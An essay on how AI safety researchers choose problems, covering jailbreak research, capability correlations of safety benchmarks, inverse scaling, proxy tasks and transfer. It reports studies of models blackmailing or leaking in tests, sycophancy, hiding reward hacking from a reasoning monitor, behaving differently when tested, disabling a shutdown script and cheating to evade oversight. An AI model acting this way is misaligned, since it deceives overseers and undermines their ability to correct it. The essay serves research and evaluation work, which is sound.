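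The methods for finding attacks didn't carry over well from images to text either. A program attacking an image model can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the model's error, then adjust all the pixels in the direction that increases the error most. Words can't change by tiny amounts, so the program has to choose among a huge number of possible texts. Researchers tried to make this easier by searching for text that leads the model to begin its reply with something like "Sure". According to Rando and colleagues, such searches are close to random, and human experts still find stronger attacks.

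*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten et al., 2025) identifies some lessons from work on image defences that do carry over to language models. The most important is to test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works, instead of relying on secrecy. Researchers who followed this and a few other principles broke most of the early image defences. Attackers have since broken several language-model defences with simple changes of method, and many people seem to have had to relearn the lesson.

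Other lessons from image research apply less well to language models. With images, an attack with no limit on how much it can change should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the whole picture. If a defence appears to survive such an attack, the test must be flawed. But automated attacks on language models often fail even when they have no limit and the model has no special defence, so a failed attack doesn't show whether the test is sound. Mathematical proofs that no small change can alter a model's answer were already hard to produce for large image datasets, and Schwinn and colleagues expect language to make them harder still.

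So the image research seems to have helped more with testing defences than with building them. It was also useful as a warning about some recent defences, which look inside a language model for signs that it is about to produce something harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that later attacks defeated similar detectors for altered images, and that some of the new defences have already failed too.

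Both papers argue a position, and neither measures what the research achieved for the effort spent on it. Nobody knows what the same people would have discovered if they had spent those years on spam or fraud. Rando and colleagues also discuss the view that the field is making progress, since newer models are harder to attack and companies' filters protect users. They accept that this may be true of typical attacks but see little improvement against the strongest ones, which matter more as models become capable of greater harm.

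Security researchers still give these attacks a lot of attention. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined papers from four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024. Over half of the papers on AI were about adversarial examples, tampering with training data or attempts to copy a model. Toxic content and false information made up 47% of the incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to AI vendors. They warn that this comparison is imprecise, and security conferences would naturally attract papers about attacks regardless of what other problems AI systems had.

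Rando and colleagues accept two reasons for studying attacks, to deal with a real security weakness or to understand how models work, and want each paper to state which applies. When the aim is to deal with a real weakness, a vaguely defined attack can be worth reporting if the possible harm is clear and immediate. When the aim is to understand models, they still recommend narrow problems with exact rules, like the image game, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a defence is an improvement. Schwinn and colleagues likewise want researchers to test one type of harm at a time on models that anyone can download.

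## Can measurement show which problems will outlast better models?

A researcher who follows either rule can spend a year on a problem that the next generation of models would have solved anyway. Invented citations may be such a problem under the impact rule, if better models invent fewer of them. The property rule can lead to the same mistake, because an argument that some failure will get worse with capability can be wrong. Ren and colleagues suggest first measuring whether more capable models already score better on a safety benchmark. If they do, scores will probably keep rising as companies build better models, and a safety researcher could do more good elsewhere.

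### Calculating a capabilities correlation

The method starts with a measure of general ability. Ren and colleagues took 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as school maths problems and medical exam questions, and put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores wouldn't count for more than the others. Each model's capability score is then a weighted sum:

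capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's rescaled score on the first benchmark and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. The weights, known as the first principal component, spread the models' totals as far apart as possible. Their squares must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights would always increase the spread. With two benchmarks whose scores tend to rise together, both weights would be about 0.71, and a model one standard deviation above average on both would have a total of about 1.4. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the rest, so the total captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models in the study.

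The next step is to rank the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, after flipping any score for which lower is safer. The capabilities correlation is the rank correlation between the two lists. If no models tie, it is

capabilities correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It runs from 1, when the two orders are identical, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other.

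Suppose a researcher has five models and is considering two projects, one on factual mistakes and one on flattery. In this invented table, a rank of 5 means the most capable or the safest model.

| Capability rank | Safety rank on factual mistakes | Safety rank on flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

For factual mistakes, only the last two models have different ranks on the two lists, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9. The next model will probably make fewer of these mistakes even without the researcher's help. The project might still be worthwhile if the mistakes do serious harm now and the next model is a long way off.

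For flattery, Σd² is 16 + 1 + 1 + 9 + 9 = 36, and the correlation is 1 − 216 ÷ 120 = −0.8. More capable models flatter more, so waiting for better ones is unlikely to help. Flattery is the better choice for someone worried about advanced systems, and the correlation would support an application under Open Philanthropy's condition that a failure get worse as models become more capable.

Five models are too few to rely on, though. Even if flattery were unrelated to capability, a correlation of −0.8 or lower would turn up about 7% of the time, so someone who checked 30 benchmarks could expect to find two such correlations by luck. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, for example, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how often models correctly recognise that an AI agent has done nothing unsafe. The correlation between this and general knowledge fell from 0.85 across their first nine models to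 0.16 across 20.

Rank correlation also doesn't measure how much scores improve. A correlation of 0.9 could come from safety scores that rise from 60% to 61% between the weakest model and the strongest, and a problem that shrinks this slowly could outlast many generations of models. A researcher needs to look at the scores as well as the correlation.

### The 2024 results

Ren and colleagues calculated correlations for 26 open chat models, from a tiny one with half a billion parameters to the best that anyone could download at the time. They also tested 27 base models, which have not had the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and reported mostly similar results.

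They give correlations as percentages and count anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 67.5%, and maths scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. The table shows some of the results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
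| QuALITY | Accurate answers about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite trick prompts | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
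| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, get a higher TruthfulQA score, and announce a safer product without having worked on safety specifically. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, which means presenting work as safety research when it improves safety no more than it improves everything else. It need not be deliberate. People tend to count whatever a safety team publishes as safety research, and grant applicants have a reason to describe ordinary work that way.

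Several of the high correlations result from flaws in the tests and are not a reason to give up on the problems. Calibration is one example. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, penalises wrong answers as well as misplaced confidence, and its correlation with the chat models' accuracy was 95.5%. Another measure, based only on the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of 20.1%. A researcher who saw only the first figure might wrongly conclude that better models would solve the calibration problem.

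A similar objection applies to the figure for QuALITY. Researchers use it in sandwiching experiments, which keep the model fixed and vary the supervision, so the rise in raw accuracy with ability doesn't matter there. Ren and colleagues reply that rules about how to use a benchmark are weak in practice, since people tend to drop them once the benchmark becomes popular.

At the other end of the table, the weapons result is negative because of how the score is defined. WMDP asks questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking, and the safety score goes down when the model gets them right. More capable models know more about most subjects, including these. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly points out that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 can't produce something like a weapon design. The danger is real, but the sign of the correlation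 was predictable without testing 26 models.

The results for sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI are more informative. Both concern what a model tends to do, while ETHICS tests whether it can recognise what is right. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring, but later work on AI agents fits the distinction fairly well. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), researchers have repeatedly seen agents recognise that an action is unsafe and take it anyway.

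### Do the results hold for newer models?

Much stronger models have since replaced those in the 2024 study. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, come closest to repeating that study. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers say they measure. They then compared the models' rankings on each pair of benchmarks instead of calculating a single capability score.

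Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other tests in their own group. For privacy and unsafe behaviour these correlations were strongly negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. The findings held in separate analyses of the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after it, so the general pattern doesn't seem specific to the models of 2024.

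Desai and colleagues also show how a safety test can measure something other than safety. In one question from BBQ, a popular test of bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The text doesn't include this information, so a model that answers "John" might be biased or might be bad at reasoning. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

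Two tests of the same safety concept often ranked the models differently, so a researcher can't treat the correlation for one bias benchmark as the figure for bias in general. The scoring method matters too, because benchmarks graded by a language model tended to rank models alike even when they were supposed to measure different things.

For agents, the evidence is less settled. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* mentions preliminary signs from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. Wang and colleagues tested whether models would blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, the more capable ones tended to do so more, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and avoiding these behaviors. When the researchers expanded the set to 40 models,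 the correlation was −0.16. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78, so they can't tell whether the relationship has weakened.

Another difficulty is that models differ in more than ability. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds that scores on different capability benchmarks are still strongly correlated, at 0.79 on average, but also that they climb steeply with release date. Newer models have usually had more safety training too. If a safety score rises from one generation to the next, the cause might be the work of safety researchers, and in that case they should not stop because the score is rising.

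Wang and colleagues' data suggest that developers' choices matter a lot. Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. Among models from the same company, the correlation between capability and safety averaged close to zero. This is weak evidence because each company contributed only a few models, but it is a reason not to attribute the overall correlation to capability alone.

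In newer work on sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the leading ones of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024. They plotted the models by release date, not capability, so this doesn't directly contradict the earlier figure of −66.8%. Sycophancy seems to have stopped getting worse without going away, so it is still a better choice than a shrinking problem.

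Sycophancy also seems to be avoidable. In tests reported in *FIGS* (2026), eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, were often sycophantic by default. An instruction to put accuracy first made all of them less sycophantic, but they then more often failed to support users when support was appropriate. A researcher could still usefully look for a way to reduce sycophancy without losing appropriate support.

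### Is alignment theory a poor guide?

Ren and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from their results. They call alignment theory, the practice of reasoning from a high-level risk to a research problem, a "counterproductive paradigm for guiding ML safety research". They list plausible arguments for and against working on areas such as truthfulness and robustness, then show that the measured correlation often depends on the benchmark. They still think speculation can help identify possible failures, but they object to using long chains of verbal argument to settle how machine learning will behave.

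The correlations show that intuitive arguments are unreliable about particular benchmarks. But Ren and colleagues wrote the arguments they tested, and it would have been fairer to ask alignment theorists to predict the correlations in advance. The paper skips the arguments for weapons knowledge because it treats a negative correlation as obvious, but this correct judgment is also an intuitive argument.

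Sycophancy does not fit Ren and colleagues' conclusion well. Cotra's 2021 argument about training on human approval anticipated something close to it a year before Perez and colleagues measured it. Ren and colleagues took their sycophancy test from the Perez collection, which also includes questions about topics such as self-preservation. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, say those questions test for behaviours that researchers had hypothesised would matter for the safety of advanced AI. In an appendix, Ren and colleagues report that scores on these "advanced AI risk" questions had a correlation with capability of −42.6% in chat models and −60.6% in base models. So at least some of the problems that people predicted from theory were worse in more capable models.

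The correlation also can't replace theory, because a low one doesn't show that a problem matters. A benchmark that scored models by tossing a coin would have a correlation of about zero, and so might a test of whether a model prefers odd numbers to even ones. Ren and colleagues accept that a low correlation says little about a benchmark's quality. Someone still has to argue that the property being measured is dangerous, and for advanced systems this argument will be partly theoretical.

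The method also can't assess a behavior that no tested model shows. If every model refuses to sabotage its developers in every test, their scores are identical and the correlation is undefined. Wang and colleagues had a milder form of this problem when half of their models refused every request in one jailbreak test, so they had to average over three kinds of jailbreak to tell the models apart.

The correlation may give little warning even when a dangerous property has begun to appear. Suppose that the most capable of 26 models sometimes sabotages its developers and the other 25 never do. With the usual treatment of ties, the correlation is only −33%, which Ren and colleagues would count as low. The individual results would worry a researcher much more than the correlation alone.

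A sensible use of the method is to check one step of an existing argument. When a researcher claims that a problem will get worse with capability, and models already show the problem to different degrees, measuring the correlation between the two takes little effort and can prove the researcher wrong. If no model shows the problem yet, the lack of a correlation is not a reason to reject the task.

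### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Another approach is to look for tasks that models get worse at as they grow, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 contest in which researchers offered up to $250,000 in prizes for examples. Each entrant had to supply at least 300 test questions and explain why the task mattered. The organisers also ran the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting the quirks of one company's models. They paid people to check the answers, because an entrant could produce inverse scaling by marking right answers wrong.

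There were 99 submissions over two rounds. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000, and none was good enough for a second prize or the grand prize of $100,000. McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes for the trends they found:

- The model follows what it has memorised instead of its instructions, for example by using the ordinary value of π after the prompt has redefined it as 462.
- It imitates bad reasoning that is common in its training text.
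- It does an easier task that resembles the real one, such as answering a question as though the word "not" weren't there.
- It draws the wrong lesson from examples in the prompt. After seeing several good bets that won, it may call a good bet a mistake because it lost.

Some of these trends reversed before the organisers had published their full paper. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested the 11 winning tasks on PaLM, a Google model trained with about five times as much computing power as any in the contest. As PaLM grew, performance on six tasks fell and then rose again in the largest version, performance on one rose throughout, and four still showed inverse scaling. Adding a single worked example to the prompt removed the steady decline on those four.

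Wei and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. A small model can do neither the real task nor the easier one, so it guesses. A medium-sized model has learned the easier task and does worse than guessing. A large model can tell the two tasks apart. But the large model still hadn't solved the problem. On many of the six tasks it did no better than the smallest model, and on the questions with "not" it was still close to chance.

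A reversal like this can reduce a correlation to zero. If four models get steadily less safe as they become more capable, the correlation is −1. If a fifth, still more capable model is the safest of all, the correlation for the five is exactly 0. McKenzie and colleagues also found a trend that reversed in the other direction. As models grew, they first got better, then worse, at a task that required ignoring instructions planted in their input.

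A trend is easier to believe when researchers can explain why it should continue. A model that overlooks the word "not" will probably stop doing so once it is capable enough. But training on human approval may reward flattery no matter how capable the model is, which could be why sycophancy has lasted.

### When models reason for longer

Models can also improve without getting larger, by writing out more reasoning before they answer. Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes a model do worse. In one, the user mentions having an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probability and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little reasoning, but only 85–90% of the time when it reasoned at length.

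When the prompt included five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. This may overstate the effect of reasoning, because a model that is already confused might write more. The fall didn't appear when researchers told R1 how much to reason. Claude Opus 4 did worse with more reasoning whether or not it was told how much to reason, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning itself hurt performance.

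The problems in the 2022 contest's winning tasks grew with model size but mostly did not grow with more reasoning, so Gema and colleagues had to build new tasks to find problems that did. Accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high.

Gema and colleagues also tried 15 safety tests from the Perez collection. When asked about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the answer that showed no wish to survive 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% with a lot. OpenAI's o3 went slightly the other way, from 72% to 76%. They highlighted this test because the trend was clear. Most of the others showed weak or noisy changes, so the results don't show that longer reasoning generally makes models less safe.

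The effect on accuracy looks more general. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that accuracy typically rises as reasoning gets longer, then falls. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) finds that extra reasoning stops helping after about 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes extra reasoning that is only wasteful from extra reasoning that makes the answer worse, and finds both in leading models.

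A capabilities correlation normally uses one safety score per model, so it can miss problems that depend on how long the model reasons. Researchers can avoid this by testing each model at several reasoning settings. When Conlon and Schwardmann tested three models for sycophancy this way, the results changed by only a few percentage points, in no consistent direction.

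## When can a task on today's models stand in for a problem of later ones?

All of these measurements describe existing models. To study a problem of advanced systems that they can't yet observe directly, researchers usually need a proxy task, which is a task on today's models that measures progress on that problem. Its value depends on transfer, which is whether results from present models also hold for later, more capable ones. Transfer matters little under the impact rule, because a project that prevents harm this year has already achieved its goal. Under the property rule, a result that doesn't transfer loses most of its value.

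### The case for expecting transfer

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists approximate continuity among the assumptions behind Google DeepMind's safety research. This is the expectation that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly, without large jumps, as developers put in more computing power, data and research effort. If this holds, researchers could test a safety method on each generation of models, find out what breaks and fix it before the next generation.

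The assumption allows for some sudden improvements, which are manageable if they are rare, affect only narrow skills and don't take a model from hopeless to reliable in a single step. Shah and colleagues say that performance on a narrow task almost never goes from chance to above 90% in one round of scaling up. They also cite a search through the history of technology that found several enormous jumps but suggested that one in AI was fairly unlikely. When thousands of people work on different parts of a problem, a breakthrough on one part usually leaves the others as bottlenecks.

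Continuity also lets Shah and colleagues defer some problems. Research on a distant risk may produce a remedy that turns out to be unworkable or unnecessary, and remedies are easier to design once people know how the dangerous capability will arise. But for severe harms, people can't wait for conclusive evidence, so Shah and colleagues work on risks they can already foresee and defer more speculative ones. They are preparing for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They defer goal drift, in which a model's goals change as it learns new concepts during use, and the new risks of superintelligence.

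Deferring a risk is safe only if

time from first evidence to serious harm > time needed to develop a remedy

Continuity doesn't guarantee enough time to fix a problem after it appears, because Shah and colleagues expect progress to be smooth relative to inputs such as compute and research effort, not relative to time. Suppose a problem appears two model generations before it becomes dangerous, and a remedy takes a year to develop. If generations are eight months apart, researchers have 16 months and can start when the problem appears. If AI systems take over much of AI research and a new generation arrives every three months, researchers have six months and need to start before the problem appears. Shah and colleagues hope that AI will speed up safety research as well, but they acknowledge that a misaligned model could sabotage the research it does.

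They also assume that developers will keep building AI in roughly the present way, and accept that many of their plans would not suit a new approach. If one took over, researchers might have learned little about later models from today's, just as someone who spent the 1890s finding better ways to clear horse manure from city streets would have learned little about car exhaust.

### Why success on present models may mislead

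Research that doesn't transfer can do harm as well as waste time. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examined 29 areas of AI research for their bearing on human survival and warned that advances in them were not guaranteed to help if people used them without enough forethought and oversight. For example, a company might release a powerful model because its safety method had worked well on weaker ones. If the method then failed, the company would have been better off without the false confidence it gave them.

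Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, describes four ways in which apparent success could be misleading:

- The Lance Armstrong problem is that training may teach a model to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean, but had been doping all along.
- The King Lear problem is that a model may behave well only while people have power over it. Lear found out what two of his daughters were like after he had given them his kingdom.
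- The lab mice problem is that present models may be too limited to show the behaviour researchers need to study.
- The first contact problem is that systems far more capable than people may be so unfamiliar that methods developed on human-level AI stop working.

The lab mice problem should shrink as models improve, and had already shrunk a good deal by late 2026. The Armstrong problem probably grows for the same reason, because a more capable model is better at noticing when it might get caught. The Lear problem is harder to escape, because researchers can't safely give an AI a real opportunity to take over. Karnofsky compares it to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars controlled their emissions in laboratory tests but produced up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide on the road, though regulators could at least test those cars on real roads.

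Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that most current research misses the hardest part of the problem. He expects a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities start to generalise far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who had more surviving children. Human instincts served that end fairly well for a long time, but then people developed culture and technology, and invented birth control, which let them follow those instincts without having children.

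A system might gain most of its new abilities from somewhere other than its training, much as people learn from textbooks as well as inheriting genes. Training that had kept the weaker system honest might then have little effect on the stronger one. Tools for reading the system's concepts could fail at the same time, because the concepts would be new. Soares still supports building such tools, but expects them mainly to strengthen some other solution that researchers haven't found yet. According to Cold Takes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, seems to have a similar view.

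Shah and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem. They defer goal drift and superintelligence, which are close to what Soares worries about, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much warning there will be. Shah and colleagues expect early forms of the problem to appear in models too weak to do serious damage, while Soares thinks the first clear evidence may come from a system that is already dangerous.

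Soares's view is hard to test because it is compatible with good results on every model before the turn. This doesn't make it wrong, but researchers can't learn much about it from current models and have to decide how much weight to give the argument on its own.

### Reasoning from the limiting case

Soares objects to safety methods that would stop working on a system with vastly greater abilities, and almost all existing methods would. The best reply is that people will encounter many less capable systems first, some of which could do great harm, and will need protection from those too.

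Safety methods can also improve as AI does. A system's capability matters relative to that of the people and other AI systems watching it, so imagining an unlimited attacker against today's defences is misleading. Partial improvements are also worth having. A method that cuts the share of actions that go badly wrong from 0.1% to 0.01% reduces failures per million actions from 1,000 to 100. People who study only systems that don't exist yet get little feedback, so they may not discover their mistakes for years.

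This reply is persuasive about accidents, but less so about a system that searches for the remaining gaps. A building with one unlocked door in 1,000 is fairly secure against a visitor who tries a door at random, but not against a burglar with time to try them all. Reasoning from the limiting case therefore seems more useful for finding weaknesses in a method than for deciding which project to start.

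### How to choose a proxy task

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes a procedure for choosing proxy tasks. It comes from Neel Nanda's team, which studies what happens inside models. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, but was disappointed by the progress that it and others had made. It now recommends roughly the following steps:

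1. Explain how the research could help advanced AI go well. For instance, developers will need to find out whether future models are safe.
2. Choose an intermediate goal, which the team calls a North Star. In this example, it is to stop models from acting differently when they recognise a test.
3. Choose a proxy task. Find a present model that acts differently under test and try to suppress the difference.
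4. Try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. Develop a more complicated method only if these fail.
5. Keep looking for ways in which success on the proxy could come apart from the North Star, and change the proxy if it does.

To judge a proxy task, researchers should imagine succeeding at it. If success wouldn't convince them that they had made progress on the problem they ultimately want to solve, they need a different task.

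Researchers can also start from curiosity. The team recommends limiting this exploration, ideally to about two weeks, and then looking for a task that tests what they found. If there isn't one, they should usually move on. Some problems have no good proxy yet. For example, future models might reason in strings of numbers instead of words, and detecting deception in such reasoning could be extremely important. But the team is too unsure what these models will look like to study the problem productively, so it would rather wait, much as Shah and colleagues defer some risks.

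Even a good proxy task can have a shortcut that the later problem may lack. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged colleagues to find it. The colleagues also received a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a clever search for those documents. It is unclear whether such a search would work on a model that had developed a hidden goal by itself.

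### Suppressing a model's awareness of tests

In the team's main example, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0% when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one, it chose the most ethical action.

Anthropic researchers led by Jack Lindsey then changed the model's internal activity as it took the tests. A model represents what it is reading as long lists of numbers, called activations. Given two prompts that differ in whether they suggest a test, researchers can use the difference between their activations as a rough direction for "this is a test". In simplified form, they then calculate

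new activations = old activations − strength × (activations for test prompt − activations for ordinary prompt)

With a direction from a single pair of prompts, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%.

The true rate could be higher, because the change only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. It could also be lower, because the direction might contain something related to misbehaviour itself, and subtracting it could then cause bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind's team doesn't think this happened, but calls it an important possibility to check. The team also considers the tests highly contrived, and says the model may have been responding more to signs of fiction than to signs of a test.

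Several directions stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning tests but didn't make it blackmail anyone. Researchers could easily fool themselves by trying many directions and keeping the one that produced the most blackmail, which would tell them little about how the model behaves when it thinks a situation is real. It is better to choose a direction by how well it suppresses test awareness and only then measure misbehaviour.

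This case gives the property rule some support. People had predicted for years that models would behave differently when tested, but before 2025 they had seen only minor signs of it. By the time the problem disrupted a real safety assessment, a simple method was available to reduce it. However, the idea for the method came from researchers wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, not from the five-step procedure.

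### A convenient measure that hid slow progress

The team's other example is its own work on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers hoped that each feature would correspond to a concept people could understand, which would make a model's internal activity much easier to read.

Researchers judged autoencoders largely by how accurately they reconstructed the original activations from a given number of features. During 2024 the team found designs that reduced the error. Perfect reconstruction would have been excellent but was unrealistic, and nobody knew how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful, so the team couldn't tell what the reduction had achieved.

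The team learned far more when it tested autoencoders on specific tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built from autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. They were good at finding things that nobody had thought to look for, such as an internal signal for whether a model knows any facts about a person or place. In the Sonnet 4.5 work, they did no better than a direction from one pair of prompts, despite years of work on them by many researchers. The team concluded that the technique was useful but didn't justify the amount of work the field was putting into it.

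A researcher who looked only at the reconstruction scores would have seen steady progress. Proxy tasks are also imperfect measures, but it is hard to mistake a classifier that fails on new data for a success.

### What happens when people optimise a proxy

A proxy usually becomes less reliable as people work harder to score well on it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that looks for explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that lied without writing them down. The team sensibly recommends checking for such gaps regularly, but doesn't tell researchers how to recognise a gap when they care about a system that nobody has built.

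Measuring everything by proxy tasks can also discourage research whose value is harder to measure. A project that explains something new about how models work may look like a failure if it does no better than a simple prompt on the chosen task. One commenter on the team's post argues that the most important discoveries are nearly impossible to justify in advance, and asks how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the effects of theirs. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but expects too many to do so because they enjoy it.

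Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a later, clear example of a proxy going wrong. In a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The table gives the results, which Cheng (2026) quotes from the report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

| Measure | Change during training |
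|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in its solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that its reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that the model's reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. The number it mentioned openly fell by only about a tenth, so the model seems mostly to have written less about hacking, not to have done less of it. Someone who measured hacking only by reading the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

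In a comparable run where the penalty wasn't based on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so basing the penalty on the reasoning is the likely cause. One small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Shah and colleagues had warned a year earlier that training a system against its monitor could lead it to hide bad behaviour, so the result is also a modest success for predicting a problem by argument.

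A proxy can only reveal a problem that someone has thought to measure. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning showed, but nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark for that ability didn't exist yet.

### Do present models have the prerequisites?

A more basic objection is that today's models can't stand in for deceptive or goal-directed systems because they lack the prerequisites. A model whose behavior can change when a prompt is slightly reworded can hardly maintain a deception for weeks. On this view, a model in an artificial dilemma just reasons its way to one of the available answers, and researchers mistake a training failure for a hidden aim.

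A failure in today's models can look like a problem expected of later ones but have a different cause. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like a wish to survive, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so confusion may not explain every case.

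For models in 2025, a developer's own assessment also gives the objection some support. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) argued that the company's models were weak at deception on complex tasks and lacked consistent dangerous goals. But Anthropic said it wasn't highly confident that its tests had brought out the models' full abilities.

By late 2026 the claim about deception was out of date. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal said the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. After testers told Gemini 4 Argon agents never to stop, the agents pursued an impossible task for hours and sometimes posed as staff, according to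 凤凰网's Chinese news report *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026). Apollo Research has published examples of models considering whether hidden tests or a monitor will catch them.

Inconsistent behaviour is weaker evidence of inability than it seems. In peralice's cheating experiment, the newer model changed its behaviour more than the older one because it responded more to the sign that it was being tested.

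The objection is still partly right about long-range goals. People gave the model its task in the Gemini test, and persistence over several hours doesn't show that a model has its own goals that it keeps from one task to the next. OpenAI's decision isn't evidence of that either. Researchers can therefore study deception within a task directly, but they may still need to train a model to have a lasting hidden goal before they can practise finding one.

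### From minor cheating to serious harm

Most experiments involve small stakes for safety reasons. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the usual justification, that minor cheating signals worse trouble where the stakes are higher. Whether this is true is also a question about transfer, which researchers can partly test on present models.

*supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports one such test. Models were trained to cheat on tasks where cheating did only minor harm, and their rate of successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight also increased how often models cheated when they had to evade oversight to do so, from 23% to 50%. The effect was greater in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, which is a reason to worry about more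 capable models.

However, all the tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, so the models may partly have learned to cheat on tasks of that form. *why do models task game* compares tasks that are less alike. It suggests that models that bluff about a made-up software tool when asked a single question may also cheat more on long coding tasks. A general tendency to bluff could explain this link, but it could also be that some developers worked harder on both problems.

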